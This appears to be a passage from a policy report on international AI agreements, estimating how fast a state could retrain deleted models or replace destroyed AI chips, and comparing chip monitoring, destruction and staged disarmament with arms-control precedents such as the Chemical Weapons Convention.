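Gundlach and colleagues tested which inventions had produced the gains by training small models with and without particular improvements and measuring how much compute each one saved. Together, the improvements they tested raised training efficiency less than tenfold, while Ho and colleagues had found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the difference seems to come from inventions that help more as training runs grow. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, which replaced the older LSTM. A transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, but only one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could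 account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1 times a year. For very small runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been only 20-fold, less than chips improved over a similar period.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. For runs of 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were largely independent, so together they multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or a factor of 1.9 per year.

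Both of those studies deal with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also captures gains from the later stages, because it starts from what finished models can do. It uses data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the length of the tasks a model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person needs. It calculates how much compute growth would explain the increase in task length, subtracts the actual growth and attributes the rest to better methods. This puts the gain from better methods at about 3.5 times a year, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.9 to 37.

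The highest estimate comes from a LessWrong post called *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. It estimates that the compute needed to match a capability another model has already reached falls by a factor of 60 each year. One critic replied that the method was clearly unreliable because its detailed results ranged from 1.15 to more than 19,000. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also tries to estimate progress directly from pairs of models, and warns that a careless comparison could produce a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year.

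The table applies each central estimate to the same $100 million run, leaving out cheaper chips.

| Source | Evidence | Gain per year | Halving time | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 recipes and data | 1.9× | 13 months | $28 million |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1× | 11 months | $23 million |
| Ho and colleagues | Published test results, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 8 months | $12.5 million |
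| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Length of tasks that models complete | 3.5× | 7 months | $8 million |
| *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* | Later models matching earlier ones | 60× | 2 months | $28,000 |

A state that has left an agreement would care about the catch-up rate, because it wants to regain a capability that someone has already achieved. Catching up is probably faster than advancing the frontier, because followers can read what the leaders published and train on the outputs of the leaders' models. But the figure of 60 is too uncertain to plan around.

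However, reported efficiency gains may overstate how much compute a state would save when retraining a deleted model, because the gains can depend on the scale of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses at how AI companies calculate the rumoured gains of ten times a year. In his invented example, a company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, a gain of about 3.3 times. If it had used the 2026 methods on a run of only 10^25 FLOP, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match the result, a gain of 2.5 times. A state that rebuilds an old model with less compute is training at a smaller scale than the first time, so the lower kind of figure applies.

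### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of each generation of the company's models. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower loss means better predictions. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) explains that he wanted developers to adopt shared limits based on this measure.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of these figures, fits two straight lines to the loss of 13 models tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ratio could be anywhere from four to ten,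 depending on how the trend is fitted.

Dividing the eight-month halving time by seven would be a mistake, because loss falls when a developer uses more chips as well as when it has better methods or data, and a graph of loss against release date does not separate these causes. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and moved to larger runs. If so, the curve is steep partly because of this backlog, and the pace may not last.

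There are also doubts about the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's test sample was small and that the figures may not account for a change in how its models split text into units, though he still thinks the improvement is real. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and Techkoll reports that two indices of overall capability show no matching break in trend. These results give reason to suspect that an estimate based on 2012–2023 is now too slow, but they do not give a new value of h.

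### Distillation and surviving models

Distillation lets a developer recover part of a deleted model's ability without repeating the original training. The developer asks a surviving model, the teacher, many questions and trains a new model on the answers. The answers replace some of the lost data and training methods, since they reflect the training that made the teacher good.

The teacher could be a published model, a rival's commercial service or a smaller model that the agreement let the state keep. A rival can close accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, but nobody can cut off access to a published model that the developer runs on its own machines. If the teacher's weights are published, the developer can also skip the early stages of training and continue from those weights. Distillation works less well for recovering abilities that no surviving model has, so it matters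 most when the deleted model was only a little ahead of the best one left.

How much a state can recover also depends on which training stage it has to repeat. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Loss does not reflect such gains at all, which Anthropic's chief science officer considers one drawback of using it to set limits (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

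If an agreement had required OpenAI to delete o3 but let it keep a pretrained model of GPT-4o's standard, the company would have had to repeat only the later training, which it already knew how to do. To make deletion hard to reverse, negotiators would also have to require deletion of the pretrained model from which the dangerous one was built, even if that model is harmless by itself.

### AI that does AI research

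The halving formula assumes that research continues at a steady pace. AI systems now do part of that research, which could shorten the halving time while an agreement is in force.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues from this in METR's *Notes* that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, believes AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments, though he thinks one could still come. If doubling the speed of research cut the halving time from eight months to four, the $100 million run would cost $1.6 million after two years.

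Progress might also keep accelerating. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulates AI research with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and finds that it speeds itself up indefinitely in 49 per cent of simulations. The biggest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress, for which he finds that published estimates differ by a factor of ten. An agreement that requires a state to delete its most advanced models but lets it keep using other capable ones would leave it with much of its capacity for automated research.

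### Limits on research

An agreement can slow the fall in retraining costs by restricting research as well as training. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the ban. If such a ban doubled the halving time from eight months to 16, the $100 million run would still cost about $35 million after two years. After four years it would cost $12.5 million, compared with $1.6 million without the ban.

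A cap on the size of training runs may slow research by itself. If the most important inventions show their value only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, researchers barred from large runs will have trouble recognising the next one. This suggests that progress under a cap would be slower than the historical trend, though it is an extrapolation, because the study's experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters.

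Like other continuing obligations, research limits end when the state leaves. Researchers can also keep thinking while they are barred from training models. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that companies could use a pause in pretraining to find better ways to train. A state might then leave with several years of untested ideas and try them all at once, much as gw thinks OpenAI did in early 2026. Some would fail, but even a few successes could shorten the delay the research ban had created.

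### Lost data, unpublished methods and monitored chips

A state that left an agreement would need more compute to retrain a deleted model if it had also lost its data or its best methods. In Patel and Han's experiments, a developer that had to use 2019 data instead of 2025 data would have needed 12 times the compute. No agreement could force a state back to 2019 data, because the 2025 datasets in the experiments are public. Patel and Han also suspect that carefully chosen data matters less for large models. A developer's private data, such as the tasks it built for reinforcement learning, would be harder to replace.

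Unpublished methods are evidently valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that the confidential details could help rival developers move faster. If a state destroyed its developers' code and records, outsiders would not have the same methods to offer. But the engineers who invented them would remember a good deal, at least for the first few years.

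Staff experience matters because training a leading model is not a mechanical process. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the company had money, chips and some of the world's most experienced staff. Repeating a known result is easier than improving on it, but a team whose members had moved to other jobs could still lose months to problems they once knew how to solve.

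Retraining also needs chips, and other states may be watching them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At the round speed used earlier, a secret run of 10^25 FLOP on 16 of these chips would take about 40 years. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a run started four years later would reach the same capability in about seven months, ignoring limits on memory. At the slower rate found by Gundlach and colleagues, it would take about two years. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that if algorithmic progress continues unchecked, even a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model, and limits based on compute would then probably stop working.

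Monitoring delays retraining only up to the day of exit, after which the state can openly use any large data centres it still has.

### Whether the old model is still worth having

A rebuilt model may be of little use if rivals have trained more capable ones since the deletion. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If a rival outside the agreement kept up that pace for two years and its methods also became eight times as efficient, its newest model would be trained with about 200 times as much effective compute as the deleted one. The leaving state would probably try to train a modern model instead of its old one, and would have to pay what a modern model costs.

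But an agreement that includes all the leading states is meant to stop them from training more capable models. If it succeeds, the deleted model remains among the most capable ever trained. The first state to retrain it then gains a real lead, so the setback from deletion has to last longest under the most successful agreements.

### Years, months or hours

Deleting a model hardly delays a state that hid a copy or can download a published model of similar ability. A state that deleted the final model but kept the pretrained model it was built from might need only weeks to repeat the later training, or a few months if that stage was very large.

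A state that really has lost the weights but still has its chips, data and staff would probably need several months to retrain the model. The final training run takes three or four of those months at first, and less later. The gap between countries supports an estimate of roughly this length. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company, which has never had the American weights, would catch up in about six months. But that company is already well on its way, so a developer that had stopped work for years might take longer.

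Deleting a model could set a state back years if it never had the means to train one like it, for instance if an ally had supplied the weights. A state that had led in AI would face a delay that long only if it had also lost its data centres or experienced staff, and those losses would then cause most of the delay.

If retraining takes several months, the other side may still have enough time to respond, provided both sides have deleted their models and kept similar chips. When one state starts retraining, the other can retrain its own model, and if it notices after one month, it finishes about one month behind. Whether that gap is safe depends on what the first state can do with its model in a month, and the gap becomes less safe as AI takes over more of the research.

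## Destroying AI chips or closing and repurposing data centres

A state that has deleted its best models can train new ones within months if it still has its chips. To make the delay longer, an agreement would have to reduce the state's computing power. Inspectors can check this more easily than deletion, because chips are physical objects that they can count and see destroyed. But manufacturers now produce AI chips so quickly that within a year a state might be able to replace all the chips it had destroyed.

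### Six options, from hours to years

The table ranks six things a state could do with its AI hardware by how long the state would then need to regain its computing power. The times are rough estimates, except the last, which comes from Scher and colleagues.

| Option | What the state keeps | How others check | Restoration time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored use for permitted work | Everything, in working order | Inspectors, activity logs, repeated samples of work | Hours |
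| Switching off | Everything | Power use, heat, cameras, visits | Days |
| Stripping a site and storing the chips at home | Chips, building, power connection, cooling, staff | Serial numbers, seals on the store | Weeks to months |
| Moving the chips abroad | Building, power connection, cooling, staff | Counts on departure and arrival, visits to the host | Weeks if the host returns them; otherwise as for destruction |
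| Destroying the chips | Building, power connection, cooling, staff | Inspectors record and watch the destruction | About a year for the whole stock, much less for one large training run |
| Destroying the chips and dismantling the factories | Buildings, power, engineers, designs | Inspectors at a small number of plants | A decade or more |

A state gives up the least under monitored use, because its chips go on running existing models. Inspectors mainly have to rule out large training runs. *Summary*, a guide to verification from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how they could do it. They would count the chips and check for tampering, and the operator would log what the chips do. Inspectors would then repeat some of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. They could also insist on slow connections between chips, since large-scale training requires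 chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does. But once the state had left, technicians could quickly put the fast cables back, just as the converted American bombers could quickly be returned to their forbidden use.

It is harder to tell whether a permitted model is doing forbidden research. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That is less reassuring now that AI does a growing share of the work at leading developers.

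Others can check from outside that a data centre is switched off by measuring its power use, provided they know about any generators on the site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests thermal imaging. Partial cheating is harder to detect. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI. A site with 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts with all of them running, but only about 1.4 megawatts if its owner secretly ran 1,000. A meter on the supply line would register that, but a satellite might miss it. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s could reach their proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, so inspectors or cameras are also needed inside the building.

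A state that removes the AI chips from a data centre keeps a valuable site, whether it leaves the building empty or uses it for ordinary computing. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle has computing power equal to about 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and capital costs of $35 billion. If the chips were stored in a nearby warehouse, technicians could reinstall them in the time it takes to unpack and connect them.

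Demolishing the building as well would add little delay, because the state could rebuild it in as little as four months while it waited for new chips.

Inspectors have to make sure that nobody can repair or reuse destroyed chips. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues treats a broken chip as a working one until officials have certified its destruction. It also forbids owners to salvage parts or destroy chips unsupervised. Without the ban on unsupervised destruction, an owner could report chips as scrapped and send them to a secret site.

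Dismantling the chip factories would cause by far the longest delay, and inspectors would have few places to watch. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three of its plants support the process used for most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory that AI chips need. But some of the same processes produce smartphone chips, so the damage would spread well beyond AI. The United States and China could not do this by themselves, because much of the loss would fall on Taiwan.

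### Chips destroyed and chips produced

If the factories are still running, the earlier formula for restoring a stock reduces to

replacement time = chips destroyed ÷ chips produced per year.

Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold or delivered by January 2026 at more than 15 million. Five major suppliers shipped about 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of sales by company. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

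If sales kept to that trend, suppliers shipped about nine million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, and the world's stock reached about 37 million by the end of September. Shipments of Google's chips are consistent with this estimate. Epoch AI puts them at two million H100-equivalents that quarter, just over a fifth of the estimated total, and they also made up just over a fifth of shipments in late 2025.

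At nine million a quarter, manufacturers could replace the entire stock in about a year. If production kept growing at the same pace, they would need about eight months.

A state that has left an agreement can become dangerous before it has replaced everything it gave up. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At the rounded speed used earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents could repeat that run in just under four months.

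| What the state replaces | Where the chips come from | Time to produce them |
|---|---|---|
| The world's stock, 37 million | All suppliers, at the estimated rate for the third quarter of 2026 | About 12 months |
| Chinese companies' stock at the end of 2025, 1.16 million | Huawei alone, at its rate for late 2025 | About 26 months |
| Enough for one very large training run, 100,000 | All suppliers | About one day |
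| Enough for one very large training run, 100,000 | Huawei alone | About ten weeks |

The figure for China's stock is an Epoch AI estimate quoted in *Weekly*, a newsletter on the chip industry, and excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms use abroad. The estimate of 26 months is probably too long, because China has other chipmakers and Huawei's production has probably grown. If it grew as fast as the world's, Huawei could replace the stock in a little over a year. In every case the state would also need time to install the chips.

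These figures depend heavily on who is willing to sell. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips. A departing state with no advanced factories could therefore have access to almost none of the output. Finland is waiting for its landmines partly because most of its usual suppliers still belong to the Ottawa Treaty, and a state without chip factories would be in a much worse position. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues relies on this dependence on suppliers. Its members would normally have to refuse to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to any state outside the agreement, and that duty would still bind them after a customer had left.

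### The remaining life of a chip

AI chips last a few years, so a state that destroys one gives up only its remaining working life. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical lifespan at three to six years. Sales have grown so fast that the average chip in the stock is about a year old. If chips last five years, 37 million of them have about 150 million chip-years left, and one year's production at the present rate adds another 180 million.

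If chip production kept growing 2.5-fold each year, today's chips would provide only about 14 per cent of the world's AI computing power in two years. If a state destroyed all its current chips but could keep buying new ones, the loss would soon matter little.

A limit on production would have a more lasting effect. If factories stopped making AI chips, most existing chips would probably be out of service by the early 2030s without anyone destroying them, although owners could extend their life with repairs and lighter use. The draft would let its governing council cap yearly production so that members could replace old chips but not build up a reserve. It is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips. Scher and colleagues worry that a country might join, build its own supply chain while it had access to the equipment, and then leave. The cap would no longer bind it, so it could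 increase production at once.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors have a better chance of finding hidden chips than hidden copies of a model, because every chip comes out of a factory that keeps records. As they did with South Africa's uranium, they could compare what producers made with what owners declare:

chips produced = chips declared + chips destroyed + unexplained difference.

Small errors would still matter, because one per cent of 37 million is 370,000, more than three times as many as the large training run in the table needs. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for particular chips and quarters have a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Inspectors with access to company records should be much more accurate, but smuggling would leave gaps even in good records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into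 China.

Outsiders already know where much of the stock is. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that held an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. Scher and colleagues believe that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

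### Gathering the chips into monitored sites

Scher and colleagues at MIRI chose monitored use for their draft agreement. Article V covers any group of connected chips with more computing power than 16 H100s. Each member would have to bring all such groups into declared facilities within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Each member would also give the agreement's technical body a register of the chips' locations, types and, where possible, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners would need approval to move chips and would have to apply at least 14 days ahead.

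Gathering the chips need not stop their owners from using them. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, as long as inspectors had access. Smaller groups of chips might have to move to a larger site, but their owners could use them over a network, as cloud customers do now.

The limit of 16 is a compromise between safety and what inspectors can find. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A lower limit would be safer, but even groups of 16 would be hard to find.

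A second purpose of gathering the chips is to make them easier to disable. If a member broke the agreement, the others would know where its computing power was. Scher and colleagues expect this to discourage states from breaking the agreement. But a government might also refuse to join because it would be giving its rivals a list of targets.

The draft does not require states to destroy any chips at the start. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that this makes "breakout time", the time a state would need to build a superintelligence after it stopped complying, too short. They agree that a state would need much longer if the world had scrapped its chips and chip factories. But they think inspectors can track chips and check how owners use them, so they doubt that the extra time is worth losing all the useful work the chips do.

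### Destruction at exit

Article XV of the draft would require a member that wants to leave to give up its covered chips and other key assets, such as advanced chip-making equipment. During the twelve months' notice period, the state would have to either send them all to a place abroad that the council approves or make them permanently inoperable, under supervision. Scher and colleagues say this requirement goes beyond the past withdrawal clauses they could readily find.

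If the state complied, the others would be very well protected, because it would have neither chips nor the machines to make them. The authors estimate that it might need a decade or more to build new AI infrastructure. Every member could still use its chips for as long as it stayed in the agreement.

A state that destroys its chips at entry gives up those benefits from the first day. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company earned $100 billion from four million chips of the H100's generation, or $25,000 each. At that price, 37 million H100-equivalents would cost about $900 billion to replace, though the true figure is probably lower because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property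 it takes, so American taxpayers might owe those companies hundreds of billions of dollars. Users would also lose the services that run on the chips.

Once a state has destroyed its chips, it cannot undo that decision. Under Article XV, the duty to disarm begins when a state gives notice of withdrawal, so the state can still refuse, and a departing state has little reason to cooperate. If it wants to build advanced AI, it would do better to expel the inspectors and begin training than to give notice.

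The others would then have very little time to respond. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the agreement's training limit in less than three hours and complete a run a hundred times that limit in 12 days. Even if the others detected the violation immediately, they would have to respond within days, and sanctions are too slow for that.

The first members of the draft's governing council would be the United States and China, and the council could take new decisions only if all its members agreed. Each country could also veto decisions of the technical body, which approves methods of destroying chips. Article III makes no exception for a member that has given notice that it is leaving, so either country could block the arrangements for its own disarmament until its membership ended.

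### The threat of force

Scher and colleagues do not expect goodwill to be enough, so Article XII would allow members to take "protective actions" against any state that was trying to build a superintelligence, including one that had left. These could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members should normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, except in an emergency. They would have to limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat had ended.

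The paper admits that barriers to leaving are hard to make effective, citing North Korea, which UN sanctions did not stop. It argues that an explicit threat would deter more states than a vague one.

The threat of attack is believable against a small country with a few large data centres, but much less so against the United States or China, which have most of the chips and can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Members would promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression or retaliate for it, but a state that left would no longer be bound by that promise when it mattered most. The bombing of Iran also showed that an attack can destroy equipment and still leave the attackers unsure what survived.

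Many governments would object to Article XV even if nobody ever used force. A departing state would lose its AI infrastructure and remain open to attack, so leaving would not restore its freedom of action. A government that doubted the agreement would last might prefer never to join. Scher and colleagues hope to overcome this by making access to AI chips a benefit of membership, so that staying out would be no better than leaving. That would work only if nearly all the important suppliers joined.

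### Shut-off devices, licences and foreign hosts

Scher and colleagues mention three ways to make withdrawal harder, but left them out of the draft to keep its deterrents to a minimum. All three would limit what a leaving state could do with its chips without requiring its cooperation when it withdraws.

American and Chinese officials could install shut-off devices in each other's data centres, so that either government could permanently disable the other's chips. This would be faster than sanctions and less violent than bombing. But each country would be giving its main rival the power to shut down services that its businesses and hospitals might depend on. In a crisis, either government might disable the other's chips because it feared that its own were about to be disabled. A hacker or a technical fault could cause the same damage. A state that planned to leave the agreement would also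 have years to study how to remove the devices, because they would be in its own data centres.

With licences, nobody would have to give a hostile order. Manufacturers would build a lock into every new AI chip, and the chip would stop working unless several governments regularly renewed its licence. If a state left the agreement, the others would stop renewing the licences for its chips. The objection about dependence remains, because any of those governments could threaten to withhold renewal in an unrelated dispute.

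The larger doubt is whether the locks would withstand attack. MIRI's guide warns that the security features of current chips are not designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting their secret keys. Scher and colleagues expect better controls to take another two to five years to develop. That estimate assumes the state attacking the locks would face serious consequences if caught. A state that had already left the agreement could work on them openly, with as many engineers and spare chips as it liked.

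Members could instead put their main data centres in other countries and use them over a network. If a member left the agreement, the host would seize or destroy its chips. Iran similarly shipped enriched uranium to Russia, which set Iran back further than storing centrifuges at home did. But few countries could spare several gigawatts of electricity, win the trust of both Washington and Beijing, and resist pressure from either. A host might also be tempted to use the chips itself. Governments would be especially reluctant to send their military and intelligence computing abroad.

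Members could combine a licensing system with early destruction by destroying their older, unlocked chips as new, locked ones arrived. At recent rates of growth they would lose relatively little computing power, since chips that are two years old or more provide only about a seventh of the world's total. They would keep nearly all the benefits of AI, and a departing state would have no unlocked chips to fall back on unless it had hidden some. Its restoration time would be the time it needed to break the locks or make its own chips, whichever was shorter. Nobody yet knows how long a determined state would take to break the locks.

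## Who goes first: ordering irreversible steps between rivals

A state that destroys its missiles or chips before its rival does is exposed if the rival then backs out. It has given up something it cannot quickly replace and got nothing in return. Rivals usually reduce this risk by destroying them in stages, so that neither gets far ahead of the other. But stages take time, and front-loading the irreversible steps works only if the parties finish them before one of them leaves.

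### One stage or ten

Suppose that State A and State B have 100 missiles each and agree to destroy them all. In every stage A destroys its share, inspectors confirm it, and B follows. Each side's share takes a month, however large it is. If B stops just after A has acted,

A's greatest shortfall = missiles per side ÷ number of stages.

| | One stage | Ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| A's greatest shortfall | 100 missiles | 10 missiles |
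| A's stock against B's if B stops in the first stage | 0 against 100 | 90 against 100 |
| A's stock against B's if B stops in the last stage | 0 against 100 | 0 against 10 |
| Time to finish | 2 months | 20 months |

Ten stages make it much safer for A to begin, but they leave more unfinished if the agreement fails. If B left after ten months, both sides would still have 50 missiles.

Ten missiles also matter more as the stocks shrink. A state with 90 can probably still deter one with 100, but a state with none may be unable to deter one with ten. The two sides could instead destroy a tenth of their remaining missiles in each stage, so that A never falls below nine-tenths of B's stock. After 22 stages, however, each would still have about ten missiles, and one side would have to give up its last ones first.

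A bears all the risk in this example because it always goes first. The two could take turns going first at each stage, or work at the same time with inspectors at both sites. Each side's shortfall is then whatever it destroys before it learns that the other has stopped. The INF Treaty worked roughly like this, even though the Soviet Union had more than twice as many missiles to destroy as the United States.

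A state can also go first without any guarantee if it can spare what it gives up. In 1991, after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and many of those on its ships. The United States still had its long-range arsenal, so it risked little by moving first. Mikhail Gorbachev answered with different cuts, including Soviet nuclear artillery. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (2023), a comparison of six arms control agreements, notes that these pledges were not legally binding and provided for no inspections, yet both countries largely kept them for many years. Russia later expanded its forces, and by 2023 the US State Department judged those forces inconsistent with the pledges.

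### Cooperation that can only rise

The economists Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, worked out how much two rivals would cooperate if neither could ever reduce its cooperation. They mention disarmament as an example, since complex weapons may be hard to rebuild. In the disarmament case, each state chooses in every round how many of its weapons to have destroyed in total. Each loses by destroying its own weapons and gains when the other destroys weapons. Both value a benefit in the next round at δ times the same benefit now, where δ is between 0 and 1.

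If states could rearm at will, each could punish a cheat by restoring its own weapons. In this model it can only stop destroying them. A state therefore takes its next step only if

π(c<sub>t−1</sub>, c<sub>t</sub>) ÷ (1 − δ) ≤ π(c<sub>t</sub>, c<sub>t</sub>) + δπ(c<sub>t+1</sub>, c<sub>t+1</sub>) + δ²π(c<sub>t+2</sub>, c<sub>t+2</sub>) + …

Here c<sub>t</sub> is the amount each side is due to have destroyed by round t, and π is a state's payoff in one round, given its own total and its rival's, in that order. The left side is what the state gets if it skips its step while its rival takes one, and both then stop for good. The right side is what it gets if both carry on.

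The two states therefore cannot destroy everything at once. Neither would have anything left to withhold, so each would do better to keep its weapons and let the other disarm. The same problem affects any final step, however small, so in the model the steps must continue indefinitely, approaching a limit without reaching it. Lockwood and Thomas think the economist Thomas Schelling may have been the first to see, in 1960, that irreversibility leads to gradual cooperation.

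The size of the steps depends on what they cost. Take the simplest case, in which every missile counts the same. Suppose that destroying one of its own missiles costs a state 0.6, that the destruction of a rival's missile is worth 1 to it, and that δ is 0.9. On the best path, the cost of each step equals the discounted value of the rival's next step, so

next step ÷ present step = cost ÷ (δ × benefit) = 0.6 ÷ 0.9 = 2/3.

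Each state then destroys 33 of its 100 missiles in the first round, 22 in the second and 15 in the third, and has destroyed 98 after ten rounds. If a state lost 0.85 by giving up a missile, it would destroy fewer than six in the first round. If δ were 0.6 or less, the states would destroy nothing, because each round's cut would have to be at least as large as the one before and they would run out of missiles.

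States may stop well short of full disarmament if each missile is harder to give up than the one before. In Lockwood and Thomas's example, giving up the first missile brings a state almost no loss, while giving up the last brings a loss as large as the benefit of a rival destroying one. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.8 and stocks scaled to 100 missiles, each state destroys 40 in the first round, ten in the second and about six in the third. It has destroyed 69 after ten rounds and never gets past 80, although both states would be better off if they destroyed all 100. Near the end, another joint step brings little net gain, while a state that skips its share avoids a loss almost as large as that of giving up the last missile.

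Shorter rounds help, because a state that waits less for its rival's next step discounts it less. With δ at 0.95, the limit in the same example rises from 80 missiles to 95. Quick inspections can therefore allow deeper cuts as well as safer ones. Lockwood and Thomas assume that both states move at the same time, but they show for the simple case that taking turns leaves the states only slightly worse off if δ is close to 1. Who goes first then matters much less.

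The model leaves out sanctions, reputation and everything else the two states might want from each other. Any of these could lead a state to take a last step that it would have no incentive to take under the schedule alone. The model also assumes the states are identical, which Lockwood and Thomas call somewhat restrictive.

### The chemical weapons timetable

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, most of the destruction comes close to the final deadline. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets minimum percentages for destroying Category 1 weapons, the most dangerous. The table compares these minimums with equal yearly shares and with the two-thirds path above, assuming one round a year.

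| Years after the Convention took effect | Convention's minimum | Equal yearly shares | Two-thirds path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 87% |
| 7 | 45% | 70% | 94% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 98% |

A state that did only the minimum could leave after seven years with 55 per cent of its most dangerous weapons, so the timetable is almost the opposite of front-loading. It protects a state whose rival drops out early, because the state will have had to destroy very little by then. The protection is weakest in the last three years, when the state must destroy more than half of its original stock.

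The slow start had practical reasons. States had two years to build and test their first destruction plant, and the annex's aims include gaining experience gradually and building confidence early. States had to start sooner on less dangerous chemicals, empty shells and delivery equipment, destroy equal amounts each year, and finish by the fifth year.

The annex also refers to states' interest in "undiminished security" during destruction, and to a principle of "levelling out". It defines neither term, but its use of percentages fits both. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes and the United States about 28,000, a difference of 12,000. If each had destroyed 45 per cent on time, the difference would have fallen to 6,600 tonnes. If they had destroyed equal tonnages instead, the United States would have run out while Russia still had 12,000 tonnes.

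One state's deadlines did not depend on whether another had met its own. A state that expected to miss an intermediate target could ask for more time at least 180 days before the deadline, but it still had to meet the next target in full. Extensions allowed for technical problems, but they also meant that a state that kept to the schedule might have to disarm before one that was late. Russia finished almost six years before the United States, and seems to have tolerated the gap because the remaining American weapons were awaiting destruction and both countries had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

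### Why states want a way back

Careful staging reduces the risk that a rival will stop partway and leave a state at a disadvantage, but it does not help a government that fears it will need the weapons later for some other reason. *The Irreversibility Paradox* argues that the harder a deal is to reverse, the less a state can hedge against an uncertain future, and the less willing it is to sign. Negotiators who insist on the measures that are hardest to reverse may therefore end up with no agreement.

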